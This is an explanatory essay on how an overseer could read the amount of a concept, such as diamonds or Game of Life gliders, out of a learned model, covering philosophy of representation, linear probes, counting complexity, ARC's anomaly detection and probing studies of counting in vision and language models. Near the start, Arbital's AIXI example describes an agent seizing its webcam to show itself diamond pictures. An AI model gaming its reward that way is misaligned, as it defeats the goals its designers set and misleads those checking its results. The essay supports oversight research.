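# Reading an amount out of a learned model: why knowing a concept does not mean having its quantity stored

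## What it means to know a concept and to have its amount stored

Reading an amount out of a learned model means using the numbers the model computes internally to work out how many things of some kind it represents, such as how many diamonds are in a room, how many times a letter occurs in a word, or how often an action has occurred. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such a model can be very good at recognising diamonds without storing the number of diamonds anywhere.

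The diamond example comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on an encyclopedia-like site about mathematics and alignment theory, sets the task of designing an agent that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. Diamond suits the purpose because its definition looks crisp, and the amount can be measured by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose that a system models the world well and knows about diamond. Someone still has to write a function that takes the system's model of the world and returns how much diamond there is according to that model. The programmers may know exactly what diamonds are and still not know where, or in what form, diamonds appear inside the agent's model. Arbital calls this difficulty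 "unknown representation".

Overseers could use such a function to inspect a system. If it recommends a plan, they could compare the amount of diamond it represents now with the amount it predicts after the plan, without relying on its own description of either. Designers could also use the function to give a system a goal about the world rather than about camera images. Arbital illustrates the need for this with AIXI, a theoretical agent with practically unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs. AIXI's designers can interpret its predictions about its webcam, because those are in the webcam's own format. They can't interpret the rest of a hypothesis, because no general rule translates an arbitrary program into a statement about diamonds. So they can only reward the agent for pictures of diamonds, and the easiest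 way for it to get those is to seize the webcam and show it pictures.

A commenter on the article objects that the diamond example is misleading. Diamond is so easy to define that the example tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it, which the commenter considers a dead end even for diamond. This is a fair objection to one way of giving an agent its goal, but it doesn't apply to inspection. An overseer who wants to know how much diamond a system represents needs the number regardless of how the system got its goals.

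### A total, a set of instances, or neither

Most of the experimental work concerns neural networks. A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are numbers it computes afresh for each input, layer by layer, on the way to an output. The activations together make up its internal state. The weights hold what the network knows about diamonds in general, while the activations hold what it represents about a particular room or text. So if the network represents an amount that varies with the input, that amount must be in the activations. A system's world model is the part that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. An instance is a single thing that falls under a concept, such as one diamond.

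The function is easiest to write when the model stores the total. After the model reads "the vault holds forty diamonds", its internal state contains the number forty in a fixed place and format, and the function reads it from there. Arbital describes a more exotic case, in which a program predicts the agent's inputs by simulating a universe with a superintelligent civilisation in it. To get the amount of real diamond from that program, someone would have to find the superintelligence, decode its thoughts, and hope it had already worked out the figure.

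A state can also hold the instances of a concept without holding their total. Arbital imagines an admittedly unrealistic world model made of small tokens, one per atom. Each token has a type, such as the integer 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bound to that atom. A function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. The state contains everything needed to compute this total, but the total doesn't exist until someone runs the function. *Language Models as World Models*, a talk from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, gives a more familiar example, a sentence in which Janet and Penny go to the store to get presents for Jack. The speaker suggests that a listener might represent the sentence as a list with entries for things such as the store and Janet, and offers this as a cartoon of one possible mechanism. The list would include three people without necessarily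 storing the number three.

To count as an instance, an entry must distinguish an object from its background. Brian Ball's *On Representational Content and Format in Core Numerical Cognition* describes a visual representation that records which colour is at which location. If a camouflaged object sits at one of those locations, the representation carries information about it without marking it off from its background. Similarly, a model whose state held only a colour map of a jeweller's tray would carry plenty of information about the diamonds but hold no instances of diamond.

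A state can also hold neither. Suppose a model reads "a one-carat diamond". By Arbital's definition, the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms. The state certainly doesn't contain a token for each atom, and it probably doesn't contain their number either. But a model that knows some chemistry could work the number out if asked: a carat is 0.2 grams, and twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so the stone has about 10²² of them. How reliably language models count on request is a separate question. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan) tests this by having models count repeated symbols until they fail.

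The model's knowledge of what diamond is may be equally good in all of these situations. Depending on the situation, the person writing the function has to look up a number, add up instances, or get the model to do further work.

### Storage and the cost of access

The atom tokens determine the amount of diamond just as completely as a written total would. Storing the instances differs from storing the total in how much work remains to get the amount. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that the explicitness of information depends on how quickly a system can get hold of it and use it. He later illustrated this with arithmetic. "The fifth root of 3125" and "5" pick out the same number, but the root is less explicit because a reader has to compute it to get the 5. The amount of work also depends on the reader, since someone who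 has memorised the powers of five can use the root almost as easily as the numeral.

A total written on the last line of a ledger can be read at a glance, however many sales there were. Getting the total from a heap of *n* receipts takes *n* readings and *n* − 1 additions, and if the receipts are mixed up with other papers, somebody has to inspect every sheet. Computer scientists say that reading the written total takes constant time and that adding the receipts takes time proportional to *n*. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) lists conditions from Kirsh's account, among them that symbols be easy to separate from one another and readable in constant time. The difference matters little for a small heap, but for the one-carat stone, a program that checked a billion atom tokens a second would need some 300,000 years, while the written total has 23 digits.

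Steiner objects to defining explicit content by ease of access alone. Content can be accessible without being accessed, so such a definition blurs the line between what a system is representing now and what it merely could represent. He proposes instead that content is explicit when the system has a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying it. His criticism applies more to philosophers such as Andy Clark, for whom knowledge spread across connection weights can be explicit if the system unfolds it easily, than to Kirsh, whom Steiner reads as also requiring distinct physical presence. By ease of access alone, a model that could instantly calculate the number of atoms in a one-carat stone would already have that number. The definition of a stored amount therefore requires both presence and ease of access. The quantity must already be in the internal state, in a form that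 lets one fixed procedure return it for every input with little computation.

Developmental psychologists describe something similar to the heap of receipts in human infants. Susan Carey argues that a baby who watches objects disappear into a box keeps one mental symbol for each object, up to about three, but no symbol for how many there are. The baby can still plan the right number of reaches to get them all back, because each symbol stands for an object still to be retrieved. Elizabeth Spelke, whose work on infant knowledge Carey builds on, denies that this system represents number, since it has no symbol for the total. Carey holds that it has numerical content, carried by the processes that keep exactly one symbol per object. They agree about what the infant's memory contains but disagree about whether to call it a representation of number.

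Carey also describes a second system, the analog magnitude system, that is closer to the ledger. It has a single symbol that grows with the number of things perceived, and so gives an approximate total. She takes its format to be iconic, meaning that each part of the representation represents a part of the thing, as in a picture. Ball argues that no iconic representation can explicitly represent a number of individuals. Suppose a teacup falls and its handle breaks off. An onlooker sees one object lose a part. Now suppose the handle was already broken, and somebody had placed it against the cup so neatly that the crack was invisible, then moved it away. An onlooker who knew this sees two objects separate. The picture beforehand was the same in both cases, so whatever represented the cup as one whole thing was not in the picture. Since a number of individuals presupposes individuals, Ball concludes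 that a picture-like format cannot explicitly represent the number. If he is right, the fact that a signal rises with the number of objects does not by itself establish that it represents their number, and the same is true of signals inside a neural network.

### The vocabulary of readouts

Any procedure that takes an internal state and returns a number is a readout. *Readout Representation* (2025) supplies a convenient notation. Leaving aside random variation, the network is a function *f* that turns an input *x* into activations *h* = *f*(*x*). A readout is a second function, π, from activations to whatever quantity is of interest, and a reference function gives the true value of that quantity for each input. A perfect readout of the number of diamonds in a picture would make π(*f*(*x*)) equal to the true number for every picture *x*. (If the model itself is wrong about the picture, the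 number it represents and the true number differ, and one has to decide which of them the readout is for.)

The simplest kind is the linear readout. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results and a constant:

π(*h*) = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*h*ₖ + *b*

A state with *k* activations is a point in a space of *k* dimensions, and a linear readout measures how far that point lies along one direction. A feature is a property of the input that the state encodes, often as such a direction. One feature might be "contains a diamond".

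Researchers fit the readout's weights by running the model on many inputs with known answers, recording the activations, and choosing the weights that best predict those answers. They then test the readout on new inputs. A readout fitted this way is called a probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name to Alain and Bengio, who in 2017 trained linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of networks, separately from the networks themselves, to measure how well each layer's information could be decoded.

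Neuroscientists favour linear probes for a reason that fits well with Kirsh's test. According to *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), information that a linear decoder can extract is sometimes called "explicit" because a single downstream neuron with enough of the right connections could extract it too. But a linear decoder is only a rough match for a real neuron. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that single neurons can do nonlinear things, which makes the linear test too strict, and that real connections are sparse, which can make it too lenient. A failed linear probe therefore does not prove that the information is missing. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information either, since *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites findings that networks encode linguistic properties their task does not require.

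Linear readouts also make it harder to distinguish a stored total from stored items that can be added up to give it. For example, a state might have a hundred activations, each equal to 1 if there is a diamond in the matching square of a tray and 0 otherwise. A linear readout with every weight set to 1 returns the total in a single step that takes little computation. By the definition above, the total then counts as stored, although no single activation holds it. This is consistent with Kirsh's measure, which treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

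Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a list of thousands of candidate features. A penalty for having many features active at once pushes it to use only a handful for each state. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a given feature to guess what it stands for. They may find a feature that is active when diamonds are around, but how strongly it is active doesn't necessarily measure how many diamonds there are.

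The last item, XOR (short for "exclusive or"), is an operation on bits, which are numbers that are either 0 or 1. It gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are equal.

| First bit | Second bit | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The XOR of two bits can't be determined from either bit alone. A network could in principle encode "there is a diamond here" as the XOR of two activations. If all four combinations of their values were equally common across the inputs, someone who examined only one activation would learn nothing about whether a diamond was present.

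## Defining the count, and why a test for instances does not give their number

A vault contains forty one-carat diamonds. A readout of 40 is correct if it is meant to give the number of stones, but the correct answer is 8 for grams and about 4 × 10²³ for carbon atoms. The unit also determines which events change the answer. Splitting one stone in two raises the number of stones to 41 but barely changes the number of grams or atoms. The choice of unit is easy to miss in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* gives the example that people ask how many cats someone owns but how much cat food they have. With diamonds, people can ask either how many diamonds or how much diamond the vault holds.

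Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts atoms, again only those bonded to four other carbon atoms, and defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. This includes carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. *Ontology identification*, a LessWrong page on the same problem, describes how a system that learned about atoms before nuclei would have to decide whether to count carbon-14. The definition also excludes the outermost atoms of every stone, because they have fewer than four carbon neighbours. Excluding them makes no practical difference to the count for a gemstone, but it does for a grain a few nanometres across.

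The count also needs a region and a time. An overseer who compares the vault before and after a plan wants the amount of diamond in it at two moments. Arbital's hypothetical agent is supposed to maximise the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, so a stone counts twice as much if it lasts two years instead of one. A readout written for the overseer would give the agent the wrong goal, even though both use the same definition of diamond.

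### When two detections are one diamond

"There are exactly two diamonds in the vault" means that the vault contains a diamond *x* and a diamond *y*, that *y* is not *x*, and that every diamond in the vault is either *x* or *y*. So a readout that counts stones needs a rule for when two detections are of the same stone. For physical objects, a weak rule often suffices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may be enough that things in the same place at the same time are identical and that things in entirely separate places at the same time are distinct. This rule doesn't cover partial overlaps, which are common in practice. For example, a detector that scans a photograph in overlapping windows can find one stone four times.

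The rule also doesn't cover objects made of other objects of the same kind. The philosopher David Wiggins observed that the Pope's crown is made of crowns, so there is no definite answer to how many crowns he has on his head. Wiggins also lists "crystal" as a word with this problem, and a diamond is a crystal. Natural diamonds sometimes grow into one another, and a jeweller and a mineralogist might reasonably disagree about whether such a lump is one diamond or two.

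Objects with blurred edges cause a subtler difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* uses the example of a cloud, which has many droplets at its edge that could belong to it or not. Each way of drawing the boundary picks out a slightly different collection of droplets, and each collection seems to have as good a claim to be the cloud as any other. It's then hard to say why there is one cloud in the sky and not millions. Someone counting diamonds can ignore this problem, but a program needs an explicit instruction to merge the candidates. Counting atoms instead avoids most of these problems, but few people want to know the number of atoms.

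Whoever designs the readout must also decide what it should return when the model is uncertain. If the model gives a probability of one half to the vault being empty and one half to its holding 40 stones, the expected number is 20, even though the model gives that number zero probability. The expected number might be enough for an insurer, but an overseer worried about theft would want the probability of each possible number.

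### From a test to a number

Suppose all of this is settled and someone has a perfect test for the concept. The test takes one candidate and returns yes or no. It doesn't supply the candidates or add up the answers. This hardly matters for a tray with a hundred squares, because a program can run the test on each one and count the yeses.

The difference between having a test and having a count matters more when the candidates are combinations of facts. Suppose that whether a vault contains a diamond depends on twenty yes/no facts that the model lacks, such as which deliveries arrived and which locks held. Suppose also that a test, given all twenty answers, correctly returns whether there is a diamond. Twenty facts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and each is a possible world. If these worlds are all equally likely, the probability that the vault contains a diamond is the share of them that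 pass the test. Without some shortcut, finding that share takes more than a million runs of the test. A computer can do that, but each further fact doubles the number of worlds, and a hundred facts give about 10³⁰.

Structure can provide the shortcut. Fichte and Hecher (2025), in *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, give a small example with four facts, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the condition (*a* or *b*) and (*c* or *d*). Say that the diamond is in the vault if at least one of two couriers delivered it and at least one of two guards stayed awake. There are sixteen worlds, but the couriers have nothing to do with the guards, so the two halves can be worked out separately. Three of the four combinations pass for the couriers and three of the four for the guards, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 worlds. The same trick works when the facts have different probabilities, provided that they are independent.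 With probabilities of 0.75, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, the condition on the couriers holds with probability 0.825 and the condition on the guards with probability 0.92, so the diamond is there with probability 0.759. Logicians call these tasks model counting and weighted model counting. (A "model" here is an assignment of truth values that satisfies a formula, and has nothing to do with a learned model.)

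### Valiant's result

Sometimes there seems to be no shortcut for counting solutions, even when finding one is easy. *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* (Valiant, 1979) gives the standard example. Suppose a workshop has twenty cutters and twenty stones, and each cutter can cut only some of the stones. A perfect matching gives every cutter a different stone that they can cut. Checking a proposed matching takes twenty look-ups, and well-known algorithms quickly find a perfect matching if one exists. But there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to pair cutters with stones, and no known algorithm counts the perfect matchings quickly for every workshop.

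The count can be computed from a table that has a 1 wherever a cutter can cut a stone and a 0 everywhere else. Each way of pairing cutters with stones uses twenty entries, whose product is 1 if the pairing works and 0 otherwise. The sum of these products is the count, and it is called the permanent of the table. The determinant, from linear algebra, is the same sum with minus signs on half the products, and computers calculate it easily because the signs make it possible to skip most of the work. For the permanent of an *n* × *n* table, the best method Valiant knew of took roughly 2ⁿ steps.

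Valiant defined a class of counting problems, #P (pronounced "sharp P"), to explain the difference. Roughly, a problem is in #P if its answer is the number of candidates that a fast test accepts. The textbook chapter *#P-completeness* puts it as follows. For a problem *x* there must be a test χ(*x*, *w*) that checks a candidate *w* in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The answer is then

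*f*(*x*) = the number of *w* such that χ(*x*, *w*) = 1 and |*w*| ≤ *p*(|*x*|)

where |*w*| is the length of *w*, and *p* is a polynomial that keeps the candidates from being vastly longer than the problem. A problem in #P is #P-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Valiant proved that counting perfect matchings is #P-complete.

This limits what a model can store. Suppose a polynomial-time program stored the exact number of perfect matchings for every workshop described to it. A fast readout could then return that number, so the program and the readout together would be a fast method for a #P-complete problem. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, but most complexity theorists strongly doubt that one exists. If they are right, a fast program can recognise every matching correctly but cannot store the exact number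 of matchings for every input, however well it is trained.

Valiant's theorem doesn't show that counting is usually hopeless. It concerns the time a machine needs on the worst input of each size, so it leaves open how hard typical inputs are. Many inputs have structure that makes counting faster. For example, *#P-completeness* cites a fast method for counting perfect matchings in any network that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Fichte and Hecher report that programs for model counting solve larger problems every year, even though the problem is #P-complete. The theorem is also about exact counts. The proof in *#P-completeness* uses a step (fitting a polynomial through computed values) that can turn small errors into large ones, so it doesn't show that approximating the number of matchings is hard. Most of the amounts an overseer cares about are also unlike matchings. Counting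 the stones in a tray, for example, doesn't require a search through 10¹⁸ combinations.

### Estimating the number

An approximate count can take much less computation than an exact one. The simplest method is to draw possible worlds at random, run the test on each, and multiply the share that pass by the total number of worlds. If 2,500 of 10,000 random worlds pass in the twenty-fact example, the estimate is a quarter of 1,048,576, or 262,144, with a standard error of about 4,500. The relative precision depends on the sample size and the share that pass, and hardly at all on the total number of worlds, so the method still works when there are too many worlds to search in full.

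Estimating the count from a random sample fails when very few worlds pass the test. If only ten of the million worlds contain a diamond, a sample of 10,000 will miss all of them about nine times out of ten, and the estimate will be zero. One remedy is to sample only from the worlds that pass. If two-thirds of those have the first fact true, the total is 1.5 times the number of passing worlds in which that fact is true. The next step is to fix that fact as true and sample again for the second fact, and so on until one world is left. The product of the factors is the estimate. However, Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed that for a broad class of problems, sampling solutions almost evenly is as hard as counting them approximately, up to a polynomial factor, so the remedy moves the difficulty into the sampling.

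In *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013) estimated the number of solutions to a formula by adding random parity constraints. Each constraint requires an even (or odd) number of the variables in a randomly chosen group to be true, which removes about half of the solutions. When few enough solutions remain to list, their program, ApproxMC, counts them and doubles the count once for each constraint. ApproxMC handled formulas with tens of thousands of variables, and *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) describes versions up to the seventh.

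### What the probabilities of the sites determine

There is one kind of count that needs no search through combinations. Suppose that a mine has 1,000 sites, and that the model gives each a probability of 0.03 of holding a diamond. The expected number of diamonds is

0.03 + 0.03 + … + 0.03 = 1,000 × 0.03 = 30

This holds even if the sites are not independent and their probabilities differ. The expected number is an average over possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities. Each site adds 1 in the worlds where it has a diamond and 0 in the others, so on average it adds the probability that it has a diamond, regardless of what happens at the other sites.

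The spread around 30 depends on how the contents of different sites are related. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all sites plus a term for every pair of sites that measures how strongly their contents vary together. If the sites are independent, the pair terms are zero, so the variance is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 29.1 and the standard deviation is about 5.4. If instead all the sites lie on one seam, so that either every site has a diamond or none does, the number is 1,000 with probability 0.03 and 0 with probability 0.97. The model might also know that the mine holds exactly thirty diamonds without knowing where they are.

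| How the sites are related | Expected number | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30 | 5.4 | Almost 100% |
| All or none | 30 | 171 | 3% |
| Exactly thirty, in unknown places | 30 | 0 | 100% |

Every site has a probability of 0.03 in all three cases. Someone who could read only those probabilities from the model would get the right expected number but couldn't tell whether the mine was almost certain to contain a diamond or almost certain not to. Even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of sites would more than triple the standard deviation of the count, to about 18, because there are almost half a million pairs. To get the distribution of the count, a readout must use whatever the model represents about how the sites depend on each other, for example by having the model generate whole mines and counting the diamonds in each.

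### Counting something that nobody can define

All of these methods need a test, but for many concepts nobody can write one. People easily recognise strawberries but can't specify one atom by atom, and they may know some things only by their effects on instruments. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, proposed a way to find such a concept inside a model and illustrated the proposal with the Game of Life.

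The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead, and a cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone who knows this can count gliders by searching the grid for the pattern, at least if the model doesn't store the grid in compressed form.

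ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes scientists who don't know what a glider looks like. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. This "A-B pattern" actually occurs on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists conclude that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider.

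They could count A-B patterns, but some of those are coincidences, and observations can mislead in worse ways. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier thought experiment that its author has marked as obsolete, the observers see only the number of live cells in squares ten million cells wide. They call stable regions still life and churning ones soup. If the number of live cells in a patch of soup stayed constant, the observers could not tell it from still life.

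So ARC's scientists train a model to generate realistic sensor readings from random bits. ARC supposes that the trained model does this by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, running the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputting what happens at the two sensors. The model simulates gliders, but nothing in it labels them.

ARC's method looks for the reason that A-B patterns are so common in the model's output. It starts with a crude estimate that treats all cells as independent, which predicts only coincidences and leaves most A-B patterns unexplained. A better estimate adds a chain of events. The starting grid contains the five cells of a glider with a probability of about 0.004% per cell, and the cells ahead of the glider are probably empty. If the glider is on the right diagonal, the rules then take it through A and, 100 steps later, through B. This predicts A-B patterns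 on about 0.004% of steps, which is less than half the observed rate but forty times the rate of coincidences.

The explanation also lets a program test whether a glider caused a new A-B pattern. The program checks whether the five cells appeared in the simulation and whether their path was clear. If so, it attributes the pattern to a glider, and if not, to coincidence or some other cause. Nobody has to recognise the five cells as an object. ARC cares about this because it wants a procedure that could run automatically on models with trillions of parameters, whose inner workings people may never understand.

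A realistic explanation would list several causes. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, and another pattern, called an acorn, accounts for the rest by growing until it triggers both. A test that accepted every listed cause would accept acorns. ARC instead proposes looking for any explanation that covers at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data but doesn't cover the new case. If there is one, the program flags the case as possibly not a glider. Such an explanation is easy to find for an acorn, because dropping acorns from the original explanation still leaves 99.99% of the correlation covered.

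This also rejects some real gliders, such as those from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. The original explanation covers only gliders that form by chance in the starting grid, so the program flags those from a gun. ARC acknowledges that the scientists would have got an anomaly detector instead of the glider detector they wanted. It suggests looking for the *latest* common cause of the two sensors firing, which would be the glider itself and not whatever produced it. But this requires deciding what it means to explain a correlation in a single case, and ARC says it isn't sure the idea will work.

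Even ordinary gliders pose another problem, because every new case has some feature that was rare in training, such as a particular arrangement of distant cells. Someone could split the explanation into a part for cases with that feature and a part for cases without it, drop the first part, and still explain nearly all the training data. The program would then flag every new case. ARC hopes the structure of the arguments will rule out such artificial splits but hasn't shown how.

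The same difficulties would affect a count of diamonds. ARC's method would not count an atom-by-atom copy of a strawberry as a strawberry, because the copy's properties occur together for an unusual reason, and ARC now thinks this is the right result. Arbital's definition of diamond depends only on the bonds, so an atom-by-atom copy of a diamond would count. If all the diamonds in the training data came out of the ground, ARC's method might leave out diamonds grown in a laboratory, just as it leaves out gliders from a gun.

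Even a perfect version of the method would only classify A-B patterns. If one glider triggers A and a different glider triggers B, ARC's test should classify the pattern as not due to a glider, although there are two gliders on the grid. Gliders that travel in other directions never trigger both sensors. To count the gliders on the grid, someone would have to apply the explanation at every place and decide when a glider at one step is the same glider as at the next. Otherwise a single glider would be counted about a hundred times during its hundred-step trip from A to B.

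## Asking the model for the number

The easiest way to find out how many diamonds a model represents is to ask it. This requires no labelled examples or access to the model's internal state, and it works for any concept the overseer can put into words. But the answer also comes from a readout, the model's own output layer, which can return the wrong number even when the internal state holds the right one.

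A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step, the output layer uses the final internal state to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, each score is a linear readout of that state with its own weights. The model usually writes one of the highest-scoring tokens. Training adjusts the weights to predict text in general, and predicting counts is a very small part of that.

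As a simplified example, suppose that one activation in the final state equals the number of diamonds, *n*, and that every numeral is a single token. The output layer would always name the right number if it gave the numeral *k* the score

score(*k*) = *k* × *n* − *k*²/2

because this is highest when *k* equals *n*. With seven diamonds, "7" scores 24.5, while "6" and "8" both score 24. Now suppose that training produced these weights only for the numerals up to 49, and that all the others score low. If there are 75 diamonds, the activation is still 75, but "49" gets the highest score and the model answers 49. Someone who read the activation directly would get the right number.

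### Counting repeated actions in video

Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, compared a model's answers with a probe's predictions from the same internal state. They cut exercise videos into clips with exactly 1 to 20 complete repetitions and asked seven general-purpose video language models how many repetitions each clip contained. For the two best, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, they recorded the final-layer state from which the output layer produces the first token of the answer. They fitted a linear probe to these states using 1,000 labelled clips and tested it on clips from other videos. They also made four-second synthetic clips in which a simple shape flashes, swings or changes colour a set number of times.

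The table gives the average error, in repetitions, on sets in which every count from 1 to 20 is equally common.

| Clips | Cosmos-Reason2, answer | Cosmos-Reason2, probe | Qwen3-VL, answer | Qwen3-VL, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, all counts | 3.91 | 2.49 | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Exercise, 14–20 repetitions | 6.35 | 2.75 | 13.43 | 3.54 |
| Synthetic, all counts | 7.75 | 0.62 | 7.77 | 0.59 |

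Answering "10" for every clip would give an average error of 5. Both probes did much better than this baseline, and Qwen3-VL's own answers did worse. The baseline is a fairer comparison than the gap between probe and answer, because the probe could only choose numbers from 1 to 20, which limits how wrong it can be. Even a Cosmos-Reason2 probe trained on shuffled labels had an error of only 6.57, lower than that of Qwen3-VL's answers. The probes were also far from exact on real video. The one for Cosmos-Reason2 was exactly right for about a quarter of the exercise clips, compared with about 13% for the model's answers.

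The answers cluster on a few numbers. On the exercise clips, 13.7% of answers are 10 and 7.6% are 12. Khoshnoodi and Bargal also compared the scores that the output layer gives to the words "one" to "twenty", each of which is a single token. Across the whole range of true counts, the highest-scoring word was most often "fifteen" for Qwen3-VL and "eighteen" for Cosmos-Reason2. How often the models produce a number correlates moderately (0.41) with how common the number is in text. On the synthetic clips, the sizes of the errors imply that both models typically answered about three.

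The count becomes readable well before the final layer. After the first, nineteenth and last of the 36 blocks of layers, the probe's error was 4.09, 2.97 and 3.05 for Qwen3-VL, and 2.91, 2.51 and 2.49 for Cosmos-Reason2. So Qwen3-VL's state gains most of the information by the middle of the network, and neither model loses much of it by the output layer. The low error after Cosmos-Reason2's first block may partly reflect clip length, because that model receives four frames per second, so longer clips give it more input, and they also tend to contain more repetitions. Khoshnoodi and Bargal checked for this in the final layer. After they allowed for duration, the probe's predictions still correlated at 0.71 with the true count, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers.

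The results on synthetic clips are hard to interpret, though they look the most impressive. All the clips have the same length, so the probe can't use duration. But each model receives only about 16 frames of a four-second clip, too few to show twenty flashes separately. At the highest counts, the probe therefore can't be reading a tally of flashes the model detected one by one. It may have learned which pattern of sampled frames goes with each rate of flashing. A shortage of frames doesn't fully explain the models' bad answers, though. Even with eight frames per repetition of an exercise, Cosmos-Reason2's error rose from 2.47 at five repetitions to 4.57 at twenty.

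### Counting stones beyond the training range

A probe that chooses from a fixed list of numbers has the same weakness as the output layer in the example with 75 diamonds. Khoshnoodi and Bargal trained theirs on every count from 1 to 20, so it could return any count in their test but never 21. Testing a probe on counts larger than those in its training data requires a different design.

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count the black stones in pictures of a 19 × 19 Go board. The pictures also contained white stones, so that the model couldn't go by the total area of stones. No training picture had more than 49 black stones, but the model also learned to count up to 99 letters in a string of text. So it had practised writing the numbers from 50 to 99, but never as the answer to a picture.

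The model counted perfectly up to 49 stones and almost never correctly beyond that. Its wrong answers were mostly 49, small numbers such as 5 and 6, or blank. It counted letters perfectly up to 99 and failed beyond that.

The probe in this study takes the activations for one board position and returns 1 if there is a black stone there and 0 if not. A program then adds up the 361 results, so the probe itself never outputs a total. Pang and colleagues trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 black stones, but the sum was right for boards with up to 120. A position with a stone on it looks much the same on a crowded board as on an emptier one, so the probe's inputs are mostly similar to those it was trained on, and the program can add any number of ones.

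Pang and colleagues also report that probes on every layer were 100% accurate on boards with 50 to 99 stones, and they conclude that the model encodes the exact total up to its last layer. But this figure almost certainly refers to single positions as well, because a probe trained to choose among totals up to 49 could not have output 75. If so, the experiment shows that the individual stones can be read from every layer, which is not evidence that the model adds them up.

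This matters for the paper's explanation that the model holds the right quantity but has not learned to connect quantities in pictures with numerals above 49. The model might instead never compute a total above 49. A comparison task gives better support for the paper's explanation. The model was shown a board and a string of letters and had to decide whether the number of black stones equalled the number of letters. Between 50 and 99, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. From 100, it did no better than chance. So the model has some information about quantities above 49, but 70% accuracy on a yes/no question is well below what an exact count would give.

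Within the training range, the model's answers depend on the positions that the probe picks out. When Pang and colleagues masked those positions to hide up to three stones, the model's answer almost always fell by exactly the number hidden. When they hid five, it fell by exactly five about three-quarters of the time.

Pang and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model than their own, using 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones. The model's answers got worse beyond about five stones and were nearly all wrong by fifteen, while the sum of the probe's detections was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. They do not state which numbers of stones these probes were trained on. This would be a serious omission for a probe that chose among totals, but it matters much less for one that examines each position separately.

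### When there is no exact count to report

In some cases the internal state doesn't seem to contain an exact count. Dai and Fan (May 2026) tested how far 126 model variants could count. They gave each one a row of identical letters separated by commas and asked how many letters there were. Starting with a length *L* of 32, they drew 16 random lengths within 20% of *L* and calculated the average error as a fraction of *L*. If the error was below 5%, they moved on to longer rows. If not, they narrowed down the point of failure between the longest length the model had passed and the shortest it had failed. A model that answered *L* every time would have an average error of about 10%, so it would fail.

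Every variant lost count in texts far shorter than it could nominally handle. Past its limit, a model often jumped abruptly to a round number such as 500, even when the true count was far from it. Dai and Fan concluded that models count with a finite number of count-like internal states, much as a person counts on their fingers, and guess once these run out. They looked inside two models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, which made its first mistake at 27 items. A linear readout followed the count closely up to that point and stopped following it where the answers failed. They found similar count-related signals in the second model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B.

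A later version of the work makes the claim about fingers look weaker. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models. They redefined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time, so the new capacities aren't comparable with those from May. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Capacity also depends on the symbols. One leading model counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 when the same letters were separated by section signs (§), which wouldn't happen if it had a general-purpose counter.

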